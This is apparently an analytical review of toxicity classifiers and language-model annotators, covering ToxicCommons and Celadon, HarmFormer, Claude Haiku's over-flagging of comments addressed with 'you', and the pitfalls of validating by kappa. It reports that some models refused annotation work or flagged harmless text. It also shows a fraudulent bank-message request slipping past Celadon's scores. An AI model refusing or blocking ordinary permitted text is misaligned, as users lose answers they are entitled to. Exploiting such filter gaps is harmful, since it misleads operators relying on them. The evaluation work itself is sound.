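Arnett and colleagues built the ToxicCommons dataset to filter books and newspapers that are no longer in copyright. It contains two million passages in nine languages, each scored from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: racial or origin-based bias, gender or sexuality bias, religious bias, disability bias, and violence. A passage that mentions a stereotype or an act of violence neutrally scores 0. Implied bias scores 1, and clearly stated but unaggressive bias scores 2. Text that promotes hatred or the superiority of one group, or calls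 for violence, scores 3.

To choose an annotator model, they compared GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 with human scores on 15 passages, though the appendix prints 17, all from US newspapers. Claude refused most often, and its scores tended to be too high. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to score too low. They preferred Llama because they judged it to be well aligned with the human scores and because its weights are public, so others can repeat the work. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help and tended to raise the scores.

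They give no agreement statistic but print the scores for two passages. One reports a fight in a grocery store involving four Native American men, and the other describes how the South divided work by race. Race and origin were still separate dimensions at this stage. The scores below are from prompts without examples.

| Passage | Scored by | Race | Origin | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery store | People | 0 | 2 | 0 |
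| | Llama 3.1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| | Claude 3 Haiku | refused | refused | refused |
| Work in the South | People | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Claude 3 Haiku | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Llama matched all the human scores on the second passage but none of the three on the first. GPT-3.5's total difference from the human scores was only one point larger than Llama's on each passage.

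Fifteen passages are too few to establish much. Even a model that got all 15 right could, at 95% confidence, be wrong about up to 18% of similar passages. None of the printed passages has a human score above 0 for religion or disability, so the check could reveal false alarms on those dimensions but no misses. The check also covered only English, while three quarters of the two million passages come from collections in other languages.

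The human scores also have problems. The grocery-store passage scores 2 for origin in one appendix and 0 in another. For three other passages, the written explanation refers to an outdated word for Chinese people that doesn't appear in any of them, presumably because someone copied it from an earlier entry. The scores for those passages may still be right, but in a set of only 15, even a few errors matter.

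A language model evidently wrote or rewrote some of the passages before Llama labelled them, perhaps while correcting scanning errors. One printed example with a score of 3 describes a terrorist who was radicalised online and recruits on social media, which can't have come from an old newspaper. Another ends with a chatbot's refusal to continue. Both printed examples of severe bias about disability also read like modern prose. Celadon's training set has only 325 passages with that score, so a modest number of invented ones could have a real effect on what the classifier learned.

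### One prompt, four models

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, all at Microsoft, 2025) provides a much better check. It divides web pages into safe, topical and toxic. A topical page discusses a harm neutrally, as a news report or a medical guide does, and a toxic page promotes it. Unlike the toxicity label in comment datasets, the toxic label here covers polite instructions for fraud and may not cover a rude remark. The scheme covers five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as disinformation, sexual content, illegal activity and self-inflicted harm.

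They started from a million random web pages and used GPT-4o with a deliberately broad prompt to pick out about 50,000 that might involve any of these harms. From those they drew a sample balanced by topic, then added some unrelated pages, for a total of 491. Two in-house experts labelled each page independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, well above the 0.45 for the Wikipedia attack labels. They named the set TTP-Eval, after the Topical and Toxic Prompt (TTP) they wrote for GPT-4o.

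The table shows how well TTP found toxic pages when different models ran it, with the Perspective API for comparison.

| Labeller | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTP with GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| TTP with Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| TTP with Gemma 2 27B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| TTP with a version of DeepSeek's R1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Perspective API | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

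The same prompt gave an F1 of 0.83 with one model and 0.06 with another. Mendu and colleagues expected the other models to do worse because they had tuned the prompt on GPT-4o, so these scores can't be used to rank the models as judges of harm. The R1 model's recall of 3% may mean that it failed to follow the instructions. The table does show that a check of an annotator model applies only to the prompt and model tested, so replacing the model calls for a new check.

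The 0.83 is probably a little high, because Mendu and colleagues refined the prompt to improve its score on TTP-Eval. GPT-4o had also chosen most of the candidate pages, so toxic pages that it missed even with the broad prompt had little chance of being in the test. The broad prompt caught all of about 200 pages in an earlier trial, but the researchers had found those by typing the harms into search engines, which favours obvious cases.

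Results also varied by type of harm. TTP's F1 was 0.88 for sexual content, but 0.67 for ideological harm and 0.67 for hate and violence. Many of its mistakes on hate and violence were on pages that reported someone's hateful statement without endorsing it.

TTP's precision also depends on the base rate. About a third of the pages in TTP-Eval are toxic, compared with 2.1 to 4.1% of pages in the web collections that Mendu and colleagues analysed. TTP's precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 6%. If that rate held on the open web, precision at a base rate of 3% would be about 0.29. It should be higher in practice, because TTP-Eval is full of topical pages, which are the hardest harmless pages to classify. Mendu and colleagues later labelled three million pages with the prompt and trained a classifier, HarmFormer, on a sample of them.

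### Newer models that flag too much

More recent annotator models agree with people fairly well, but when they err, they tend to label harmless text as hateful. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compares hate labels from OpenAI's gpt-5-mini with human labels on text written by language models, which is closer to assistant turns than comments are. The two agreed on 86.4% of 7,838 texts. gpt-5-mini labeled 748 texts hateful that people had labeled harmless, and 270 texts harmless that people had labeled hateful. On 900 newly generated texts, agreement was 87.6%, with 58 errors of the first kind and 19 of the second.

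Hakimi and colleagues found that the wording of the question can change the number of flags about as much as the choice of model. They studied hostility to immigrants in comments on the accounts of German political parties. In a pilot, they asked people a single overall question, but agreement was very low. They replaced it with two questions, which asked whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrays immigrants negatively. GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2% of the comments with the single question and 21.8% with the two questions. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, flagged 30.6% with the two questions.

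GPT-5.2 was probably somewhat too strict even with the better prompt. The crowdworkers flagged 21.7% of the comments in the human-labelled test set, almost the same share as GPT-5.2, but the researchers had deliberately drawn extra comments that GPT-5.2 had flagged with the single question. In the full collection, people would probably have flagged fewer than 20%.

Even so, classifiers trained on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 did better on the human-labelled test set than classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost. ToxicCommons lacks a comparable test against human labels. Because GPT-5.2 supplied six and a half times as many labels, the result is stronger evidence that its labels are better value for money than that each label is better. The advantage also depended on the two-question prompt. The other combinations of model and prompt flagged too many comments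 about border control and economic competition, which suggests that they misclassified criticism of a policy as hostility to a group.

### Comments that say "you"

Over-flagging is harder to correct when it mainly affects one kind of harmless text, such as the comments containing "you" that Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged too often. Yue and Vance measured this on 1,251,487 Civil Comments posts in reply threads. The crowd labeled 7.6% of them toxic, while Haiku, given the crowd's question and definitions, labeled 22.3% toxic. Yue and Vance then sorted the comments that the crowd considered non-toxic by their number of second-person words, such as "you", "your" and "yourself".

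| Labeller | Flagged, no second-person words (%) | Flagged, four or more (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1 | 50.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5 | 51.5 |
| Detoxify | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| One human rater | 5.9 | 10.0 |

The human figures compare one randomly chosen rater of each comment with the majority of the other raters. The Sonnet figures are from a 5% sample. Detoxify is a small open classifier trained on human labels of Wikipedia comments, and here it flagged as many comments overall as the crowd did.

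Yue and Vance cite three findings against the objection that people who say "you" four times in a comment are often being rude and that the crowd was too lenient. The pattern appears among comments of similar length. It also appears among comments in which no rater saw any toxicity or insult, where Haiku's rate rises from 8.3% to 42.9%. Finally, other raters, who could see the comment being answered and so knew whom the "you" referred to, found less toxicity in the replies than the original raters did.

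A fixed rule changed "you" to "they", "your" to "their", and so on, to test whether the word "you" itself led Haiku to label replies toxic. Haiku then labelled the original and rewritten replies together, in shuffled order. It labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among clearly non-toxic replies at least two levels down in a thread, the rewrite lowered Haiku's flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in similar replies raised the rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

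A mechanical rule can produce awkward sentences, so they also had Sonnet paraphrase each comment twice, once keeping "you" and once in the third person. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person. The word also affected Haiku's labels on comments that really were toxic, where the mechanical rule lowered the flag rate from 74.0% to 65.1%.

The pronoun explains only part of the gap in the table, though. Among non-toxic comments, Haiku's flag rate was about 39 points higher for those with four or more second-person words than for those with none, and changing the pronouns lowered it by only 12 points. The rest of the gap must come from things that accompany direct address and remain after the pronouns change, such as questions, disagreement and a combative tone.

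### Uniform errors and structured errors

Yue and Vance examined the claim that online discussions become more toxic as replies pile up. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. A labeller that over-flags comments containing "you" will therefore find more toxicity deeper in the thread. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply when measured with the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points when measured with Haiku's.

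They prove a formula that separates the errors capable of doing this from the rest. Write the trend as a weighted sum of labels, L = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is 1 if comment i counts as toxic and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is positive for deep comments and negative for shallow ones, and the weights sum to zero. As before, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. Then

L(model) = (r − f) · L(human) + S₀ + S₁.

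S₀ is the sum of wᵢ(Yᵢ − f) over the comments that people call harmless, where Yᵢ is the model's label. S₁ is the sum of wᵢ(Yᵢ − r) over the comments that people call harmful. The formula follows from writing each Yᵢ as its class average, f or r, plus the difference from that average. The weighted differences add up to S₀ + S₁. The averages contribute r times the total weight of the harmful comments, which is L(human), plus f times the total weight of the harmless ones, which is −L(human) because all the weights sum to zero.

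If errors within each class are spread evenly over the thread, S₀ and S₁ are about zero. The model's trend is then the human trend multiplied by r − f, which is weaker but has the same direction as long as r is larger than f. Only errors that vary with the structure of the conversation can create a trend or reverse one. For Haiku, r is 0.651 and f is 0.188, so the human trend contributes 0.463 × (−0.12), or about −0.06. S₀ is 0.94 and S₁ is 0.04. Nearly all of Haiku's rising trend comes from S₀, because Haiku flagged harmless comments more often the deeper they were in the thread.

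The same reasoning applies to any comparison of harm rates between groups of texts, such as long and short chats, chats in two languages, or chats before and after a policy change. The difference between the two rates is also a weighted sum of labels, with weights that sum to zero.

### Why agreement can look fine

Researchers usually validate an annotator model by measuring its agreement with people on a few hundred texts. The most common statistic is Cohen's kappa,

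κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of texts on which the two agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. It uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

Kappa depends only on the total numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Moving every false positive from the top of the thread to the bottom changes neither these totals nor kappa, but it can reverse the trend. Yue and Vance calculate that a model with a kappa of 0.9, which most researchers would consider very good, could produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level even if it flags as many news comments as the crowd does.

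Their own comparisons include an example of this. Haiku's 0-to-100 ratings, with the threshold set to match the crowd's flag rate, had a kappa of 0.31, better than the 0.26 of Gemma, a smaller open model. But on the same sample, the trend was −0.16 with the crowd's labels, −0.22 with Gemma's and +0.23 with Haiku's.

Choosing a prompt by its kappa didn't help either. The best of four candidates, which included eight labelled examples, raised Haiku's kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but made the error in the trend larger. Telling Haiku that addressing someone directly is not in itself toxic also made that error larger, as did letting it reason before answering.

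A standard correction also makes the error worse. It divides the model's trend by r − f, which would recover the human trend if all errors were uniform. Dividing Haiku's 0.93 by 0.463 gives about 2.0, because the division also magnifies S₀.

A low kappa is good evidence of a problem. Haiku's kappa of 0.25 is well below the 0.43 of a single human rater, which should have been a warning. No labeller with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed the direction of any trend in the study, but a high kappa is still weaker evidence that there is no problem. A better check is to see whether the false positives depend on whatever the researcher wants to compare.

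### What might happen in chat

Haiku also over-flagged comments containing words like "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages. Yue and Vance asked it about abuse, hate speech or personal attacks, depending on the forum, and it flagged harmless comments with a second-person word 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than harmless comments without one.

Chatbot dialogue was the exception. In Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, 56% to 75% of the safe turns at every position in the conversation address the other party, but containing a second-person word did not raise Haiku's false-positive rate (the difference was −0.2 points). Safe turns with three or more such words were still flagged more often than turns with none, so those with one or two must have been flagged slightly less often than turns with none.

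This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to label chats directly with Haiku, but these are casual conversations with older chatbots. An answer from a current assistant can be several hundred words long and contain "you" many times.

This is less reassuring for a small classifier trained on Haiku's labels of comments and then used on chat. Yue and Vance did not train one, so what follows is inference. The classifier would learn that "you" is a strong sign of toxicity, but with no dialogues in its training data, it would not learn how Haiku treats "you" in a dialogue. In the worst case, it would copy the pattern for news comments exactly and flag about half of all harmless replies with four or more second-person words. Advice is full of these words, so helpful answers about health or money would be among the most likely false alarms. Many user requests are bare instructions ("write a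 letter to my landlord") and would not be affected, so the bias could make assistant turns look more harmful than user turns when they aren't.

The effect may be milder, because a fine-tuned language model may learn that hostile address is a bad sign without penalising the word "you" itself. Detoxify, which was trained on human labels, has a false-positive rate only about six percentage points higher on comments with four or more second-person words than on comments with none. A higher threshold would fix most of the problem if nearly all turns in a collection used "you" about equally often, but turns vary a great deal in how often they use it. A developer could test for the effect with little effort by applying the rewriting rule to a few thousand harmless chat turns and checking whether the scores change.

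### Correcting the estimate with human labels

When the aim is to estimate how much harm a collection contains, a random sample of human labels can remove the annotator model's bias, whatever its cause. Suppose the model has labelled every text and flagged a share q. People then label a random sample. Let z be the share of the sample that people call harmful, and y the share of the same sample that the model flagged. The corrected estimate is

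π = z + λ(q − y).

With λ = 1, the estimate is the model's figure plus the average difference between human and model labels in the sample. With λ = 0, it uses only the human labels. The choice of a fixed λ affects only the margin of error. The estimate is right on average for any such value, because a random sample contains, on average, the same share of flagged texts as the whole collection.

The choice of λ matters when the annotator model is weak. For the news comments, a random sample of 1,000 human labels would estimate the toxic share to within about 1.6 percentage points either way. Adding Haiku's labels with λ = 1 would widen that to about 2.6 points, given Haiku's error rates on those comments, so a full correction is worse than ignoring Haiku's labels. The best λ is about 0.19, which improves only slightly on the human sample alone. At those error rates, Haiku's 1.25 million labels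 add about as much precision as 95 more human labels. An annotator model that agreed better with people would add more.

Sampling can also be more efficient than choosing comments uniformly. In Threadsafe, the method Yue and Vance propose, a statistical model predicts each comment's human label from the annotator model's scores and the comment's place in the conversation. People then label more of the comments that are hard to predict and count heavily in the trend. Each correction to a prediction is divided by the probability of sampling that comment, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are bad. In simulations on news comments, 250 human labels gave a typical margin of 1.34 points per level, too wide to rule out Haiku's rising trend. With 1,000 labels, the margin was 0.54, narrow enough to rule it out. Even 8,000 labels, with a margin of 0.16, were too few to distinguish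 the crowd's slight downward trend from no trend.

These methods correct totals and trends but don't change the individual labels. If a company's classifier flags three times as many messages as it should, knowing this doesn't help the company decide which messages to block unless it uses the human labels to retrain the classifier or reset its threshold. The human-labeled sample must also come from the chats, because human labels of comments only show how the model errs on comments.

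Sampling chats with known probabilities helps with rare harms. A researcher could have people label one in ten of the chats that a classifier flags and one in a thousand of the others, then count each confirmed harm in the first group as ten chats and each in the second as a thousand. This finds far more harmful examples than a uniform sample of the same size and still gives an unbiased base rate. However, the estimate is unstable when the classifier misses harmful chats, because each one found in the unflagged group adds a thousand to the count.

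## Classifiers built to filter books and web pages, tested on other text

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word in its training texts, so a model trained on hateful pages will tend to produce some hateful text. Before training, developers therefore use a corpus filter to score each document, and they remove, rewrite or label the documents with high scores.

A single mistake by a corpus filter has little effect, since dropping a harmless newspaper page leaves the model with one page fewer out of millions. Each mistake by a chat filter affects a user, who either gets a refusal instead of an answer or reads something the operator wanted to block. A corpus filter with a 5% false-positive rate discards a twentieth of the harmless text, which a developer with plenty of text may hardly notice. At the same rate, a chat service that receives a million harmless messages a day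 would interrupt 50,000 of them.

Wrongly removing text from a corpus does more harm when text is scarce. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that is free of copyright restrictions or openly licensed. They say that even the smallest Qwen 3 model trained on 36 trillion. An earlier version of the paper (2025) counts 886 billion of the two trillion tokens in old books, newspapers and similar works. Many of these works express views about race or sex that few publishers would print today, so a strict filter would remove a good part of the collection. Arnett and colleagues, who built Celadon for this collection, consider removing too much almost as harmful as removing too little.

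These studies provide little evidence that filtering makes the finished model safer. Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on their corpus but report results only on grammar and common sense. Mendu and colleagues gave six language models 10,376 openings from web pages and used their TTP prompt to judge the results. The result was toxic 12.3% of the time when the opening was not toxic, and 76% of the time when it was. The 76% is hard to interpret because the prompt was applied to the opening and the continuation together, so a model that added nothing would have scored close to 100%. Comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered text would be more useful, but they leave that for future work.

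Filtering can have drawbacks even when it removes the right documents. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, cite work by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text from training data made language models worse at recognising toxicity.

### How Celadon works

Celadon is a small version of DeBERTa with about 140 million parameters and five output heads, one for each dimension of the ToxicCommons labels. Each head is a final layer that uses the model's internal representation of a text to estimate the probability of the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 on its dimension. The most probable score becomes the head's answer.

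Llama 3.1 had scored most of the two million ToxicCommons passages 0 in every category. For training, Arnett and colleagues kept the passages with at least one higher score and an equal number of those with all zeros, 640,808 in total. About 36% of the training passages, or nearly three quarters of those with any score above 0, scored above 0 for violence. Llama was very sensitive to descriptions of violent events, so Celadon probably learned from many passages that were scored as violent only because they reported such an event.

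Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model gives a low probability to the right answer. For one passage and one head, Celadon's loss is

L = −wᵢ log ŷᵢ,

where i is the score that Llama gave, ŷᵢ is the probability that Celadon gives to that score, and wᵢ is a weight that makes some scores count more than others. The weights change during training according to

wᵢ = 4 · log(1 + Eᵢ) / Σ log(1 + Eₖ).

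Eᵢ is the number of passages with score i that Celadon missed, plus the number it wrongly gave that score. The sum runs over all four scores, so the weights average 1. Scores with more errors get more weight, but the logarithm keeps the differences small.

Because this formula uses the number of errors and not their rate, it can make rare classes count for less, whereas a loss is often reweighted to make them count for more. Only 325 training passages have a disability score of 3. If Celadon missed every one of them and made no false alarms, E would be 325. About 627,000 passages have a disability score of 0, and if Celadon missed 1% of those, E would be about 6,270. A score of 3 would then have only about two thirds of the weight of a score of 0.

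### Why Celadon's accuracy looks so high

Arnett and colleagues tested Celadon on about 133,000 held-out passages. The table gives its accuracy next to the share of training passages that score 0. (The paper prints all five sets of results under the heading for race, so the rows here follow the order in which it lists the dimensions. This order fits its comments on violence and disability.)

| Dimension | Share of training passages scoring 0 | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
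|---|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | 0.934 | 0.951 | 0.734 |
| Gender and sexuality | 0.927 | 0.955 | 0.714 |
| Religion | 0.878 | 0.931 | 0.729 |
| Disability | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.697 |
| Violence | 0.638 | 0.799 | 0.745 |

If the test passages have the same mix of scores as the training passages, a program that always answers 0 would have the accuracy shown in the first column. On disability, that program would be right 97.9% of the time, while Celadon is right 98.5% of the time. Arnett and colleagues say the ordinary measures are misleading here, so they add weighted accuracy.

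Weighted accuracy presumably averages the accuracy at each of the four scores, so that the few passages with a score of 3 count as much as the many with a score of 0. The program that always answers 0 gets 0.25 on this measure, while Celadon gets 0.70 to 0.75. Together, the two measures imply that for race, Celadon gets about 97% of the zeros right but only about two thirds of the higher scores. Its wrong answers are mostly close to the right score and tend to be too low.

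The disability figure is also less certain than its three decimal places suggest. With the same mix of scores as in training, the test set has fewer than 70 passages with a disability score of 3, and these passages determine a quarter of the weighted accuracy.

The test labels also came from Llama, so all these figures measure how closely Celadon matches Llama. On violence, Celadon differs from Llama on about 20% of the passages. If Llama were wrong on 15% of all the passages, Celadon could be wrong on 5% to 35%, depending on whether those differences corrected Llama's mistakes or added new ones. People scored only fifteen passages, which is far too few to narrow that range.

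### From scores to decisions

Arnett and colleagues add up a passage's five scores to decide how to treat it. If the total is at most 3 and no single score is 3, they leave the passage unchanged. They tolerate a score of 2 in case Celadon is oversensitive. If the total is 4 to 6, or if one score is 3 and the rest are 0, Llama adds a content warning. If the total is 7 or more, Llama rewrites the passage to remove the toxicity.

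This rule is lenient because no score can exceed 3, so a total of 7 requires points in at least three dimensions. A passage that calls for violence against a race and scores 3 for both race and violence would total 6 and keep its original wording under a content warning.

Celadon's label also isn't final, because Llama can judge the passage harmless and leave it unchanged when asked to write the warning or the new version. Arnett and colleagues say that Celadon is meant to quickly find texts for a larger model to examine, and that it isn't always accurate. A fair number of false alarms is acceptable in a first stage like this.

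### Celadon as a filter for chatbots

Weights & Biases, which makes tools for building and monitoring AI applications, presented Celadon in *Introducing Weave Guardrails* as its toxicity scorer for applications that use language models. Celadon's developer, PleIAs, had released it for a quite different purpose. PleIAs' page *Toxic Commons* (2024) describes tools for public-domain data, especially historical and multilingual text with scanning errors.

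Under the new settings, described in Weights & Biases' *Toxicity Scorer*, a text counts as toxic if any head gives at least 2 or if the total is at least 5. The company lists the paper's own values as 3 and 7, although in the paper a single 3 leads only to a content warning. The total hardly matters under the new rule, because if no head gives 2 or more, the total can reach 5 only when all five heads give exactly 1. The scorer therefore flags texts for a single 2, a score that Arnett and colleagues had chosen to tolerate.

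Weights & Biases says it lowered the thresholds to reduce false positives and improve recall. Lower thresholds can improve recall, but they can't reduce false positives. The new thresholds still flag every text the old ones did, and any harmless text they newly flag is another false positive.

The company tested Celadon on Wikipedia comments and on OpenAI's moderation test set. Celadon did well for its size, with the second-best recall and F1 in the comparison. OpenAI's moderation service came first on both sets, though it had an advantage on the one that OpenAI had labelled under its own rules.

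A later test on Wikipedia comments, in Weights & Biases' *AI guardrails*, includes enough detail to calculate the false-positive rate. The code samples 50 harmless comments, 50 toxic ones and 50 severely toxic ones.

| Tool | Recall | F1 | Harmless comments flagged, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celadon | 0.660 | 0.767 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.900 | 0.928 | 4 |
| Llama Guard | 0.520 | 0.630 | 13 |

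The numbers in the last column aren't in the article, but they are the only whole numbers that fit the reported scores. Six out of 50 is a false-positive rate of 12%. At that rate and with a recall of 0.66, only about one flag in nineteen would be correct in a collection where 1% of the texts are harmful. Because the sample is small, the actual false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%, but most flags would be wrong even at 5%.

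Weights & Biases still offers the scorer, and its documentation, *Weave local scorers*, lists the same default values of 2 and 5. The scorer is also part of a combined trust score, in which a toxicity flag alone gives an answer the lowest of three trust levels. According to the documentation, a score must be above 2 to count, but the code in the earlier report also flags a score of exactly 2. There are only four possible scores, so the code flags half of them, while the documented rule would flag only the highest.

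### A greeting that scores higher than a threat

No published test of Celadon on labelled conversations between users and assistants appears to exist. The closest is a set of spot checks by TrueFoundry, whose software passes messages between applications and language models. TrueFoundry's *CoreWeave Weave Guardrails Integration* explains how to run Celadon on users' messages and assistants' replies.

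TrueFoundry found that "Hi" and "Hey" each score 2 for race and origin, so the default settings would block a user for either greeting. "Hello", "Hi there" and lowercase "hi" all score 0. TrueFoundry therefore raised the threshold for a single head back to 3, but the insult "you are a worthless idiot" now passes because its violence score is 2. "I hope someone breaks her face" scores only 1 for violence and passes at either threshold.

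The classifier wrongly scores "Hi" higher than the wish for violence, so no single threshold for all five heads can block the wish and allow the greeting. A separate threshold for each head, with 1 for violence and 3 for race, would solve this particular problem. But a violence threshold of 1 would also have flagged 36% of the passages in the training set, and it would probably flag many ordinary answers about history.

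The greeting probably got its score because nothing in the training data resembled it. The passages printed in the paper are long newspaper extracts, many well over a hundred words. Celadon gives every text a score, and its score for a single capitalised word may be close to arbitrary. Even testing on ToxicChat would not have revealed this, because Lin and colleagues dropped all prompts of fewer than three words.

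TrueFoundry also notes that homophobic messages tend to score on race instead of gender and sexuality. This matters little if the classifier is only used to block messages, but it would make any count of each kind of harm in a chat archive inaccurate.

TrueFoundry doesn't report an error rate, and a few hand-picked messages aren't enough to estimate one. But the errors include one of the most common messages people send to a chatbot.

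### Two messages and five heads

Suppose a user types, "Could you please help me write a text message that looks as if it came from a bank, so that pensioners will send me their PIN?" The request doesn't mention race, gender, religion or disability, and it contains no violence. Age is not one of Celadon's dimensions, so targeting pensioners makes no difference. All five heads should give 0, and those scores would be correct by Celadon's definitions. The only threshold that would catch the request is 0, which flags everything. If the assistant wrote the text message, it would also score 0.

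Suppose another user asks why so many soldiers died in a battle, and the assistant answers, "The shelling had failed to cut the wire, and machine guns killed thousands of men as they crossed open ground." Under the written scale, a neutral mention of violence scores 0. But PleIAs' *Celadon Toxicity Classifier* includes overly graphic descriptions in its violence dimension, and it isn't obvious which descriptions are too graphic. Even the human annotators gave a violence score of 1 to a newspaper passage about the death of a child, while noting that it was not toxic. Celadon learned from Llama, which was more sensitive than the annotators.

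If the violence head scored this answer about a battle 2 and the other heads scored it 0, the Weights & Biases settings would flag it and TrueFoundry's would let it through. Arnett and colleagues would leave the same sentence unchanged in a history book. If the violence score were 3, TrueFoundry's settings would block the answer, and with an optional setting the user would see "I can't help with that" in its place. In their corpus, Arnett and colleagues would have added a content warning to a passage with that score, and the warning might well have said that the passage was harmless.

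The first case follows from the definitions. The second is a guess about how Celadon would behave, because nobody has published its scores for messages like these.

### Harm discussed and harm promoted

The web filter HarmFormer covers much more of what a chatbot operator would want to block. Mendu and colleagues gave it one head for each of their five kinds of harm, and each head labels text as Safe, Topical or Toxic. For illegal activity, a tutorial on ethical hacking is Topical, and a detailed guide to financial fraud is Toxic. For self-inflicted harm, a recovery programme is Topical, and a page that romanticises suicide is Toxic.

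The middle category, Topical, matters because pages that discuss a harm are often more common than pages that promote it. In C4, a widely used collection of web text, the TTP prompt labelled 6.8% of pages Topical and 2.1% Toxic. In FineWeb, a newer collection, the figures were 10.6% and 3.9%. A filter that couldn't distinguish Topical pages from Toxic ones would discard about three useful pages for each toxic one. For hate and violence, the ratio of Topical to Toxic pages is about nine to one in C4 and twelve to one in FineWeb.

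Chatbot conversations may well have a similar imbalance, since people ask about wars, crimes and illnesses far more often than they promote them. That makes the three-way division a better starting point for chat than a single toxicity score.

HarmFormer is a version of Longformer, a language model with 149 million parameters designed for long documents. It reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page, and it trained on 253,000 pages that GPT-4o had labelled with the TTP prompt. (The paper says that these came from 258,000 selected pages, with another 14,000 each for development and testing. Those parts add up to 281,000, of which 253,000 is 90%, as intended, so the 258,000 is probably a slip.)

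Mendu and colleagues tried several other models on the same task. Without further training, HateBERT, which did so badly on ToxicChat, had an F1 of 0.39 on their test pages, even with a tuned threshold. After training on their labels, it reached 0.81. XLM-RoBERTa reached 0.82, and Longformer reached 0.83 with 512 tokens and 0.85 with 1,024. Training on the labels therefore made a much larger difference than the choice of model or the amount of text it could read.

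The 0.85 again measures agreement with the annotator model. The table shows HarmFormer's agreement with TTP alongside TTP's agreement with human experts on the 491 pages of TTP-Eval, both as F1 for toxic pages.

| Harm | HarmFormer against TTP labels | TTP against experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Ideological harm | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Sexual content | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activity | 0.76 | 0.77 |
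| Self-inflicted harm | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Any harm | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Hate and violence is the weakest category in both columns. Most of HarmFormer's false positives are pages that report hateful statements or violence without supporting them, and Mendu and colleagues trace part of the problem to TTP, which makes the same mistake. An assistant's answer about a massacre or a politician's remarks on immigrants is the same kind of report. HarmFormer's Topical category fits the sentence about the machine guns, but HarmFormer is least reliable at distinguishing text that reports hate or violence from text that supports it.

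In the row for self-inflicted harm, HarmFormer agrees closely with its teacher, TTP, but experts judged only 59% of the pages that TTP labelled toxic to be toxic. This figure is rough because the expert set has just 12 toxic pages of this kind. If it is approximately right, HarmFormer has copied TTP's errors and learned to flag too many pages about dieting, addiction and suicide. Losing some of these pages does little harm to a web collection, but the same filter in a chatbot would block answers that a person with suicidal thoughts may need.

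Mendu and colleagues report no score for HarmFormer on the 491 expert-labelled pages, so its agreement with people on web pages is unknown. They also removed most of the safe pages from their sample before splitting it into training and test sets, so precision on unfiltered web text would be lower than the 0.88 they report.

The web categories are also difficult to apply to user turns. A toxic page about fraud teaches or encourages it, but a user who asks for a fake bank message does neither, and the harmful text doesn't exist until the assistant writes it. HarmFormer might therefore recognise the reply more easily than the request, although nobody appears to have tested this.

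### What the OpenAI Moderation set contains

HarmFormer's only test against human labels used the OpenAI Moderation set, which Weights & Biases also used for Celadon. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the moderation system for which OpenAI created the set. The system covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The set has 1,680 short texts, and 522 of them (31%) are harmful.

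OpenAI's test set contains only samples from public data, according to its *omni moderation information for developers*, so it doesn't consist of messages to OpenAI's chatbot. Markov and colleagues published their paper in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The other test sets in that document include tweets, posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, Reddit comments and Jigsaw's comments, so they don't represent conversations with an assistant either.

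For HarmFormer, then, the set tests how well it transfers from long web pages to short texts, under somewhat different rules. The table gives the scores that Mendu and colleagues report for toxic texts. Two added columns, calculated from those scores, give the false-positive rate and a projected F1. The projected F1 assumes that each tool's recall and false-positive rate stay the same but only 7.1% of the texts are harmful, as in ToxicChat.

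| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate (%) | F1 at a 7.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP with GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 16 | 0.46 |
| HarmFormer | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 21 | 0.36 |
| Llama Guard 3, with the set's categories and examples | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 20 | 0.36 |
| Llama Guard 3, with its own categories | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 29 | 0.29 |
| Perspective | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 5 | 0.49 |

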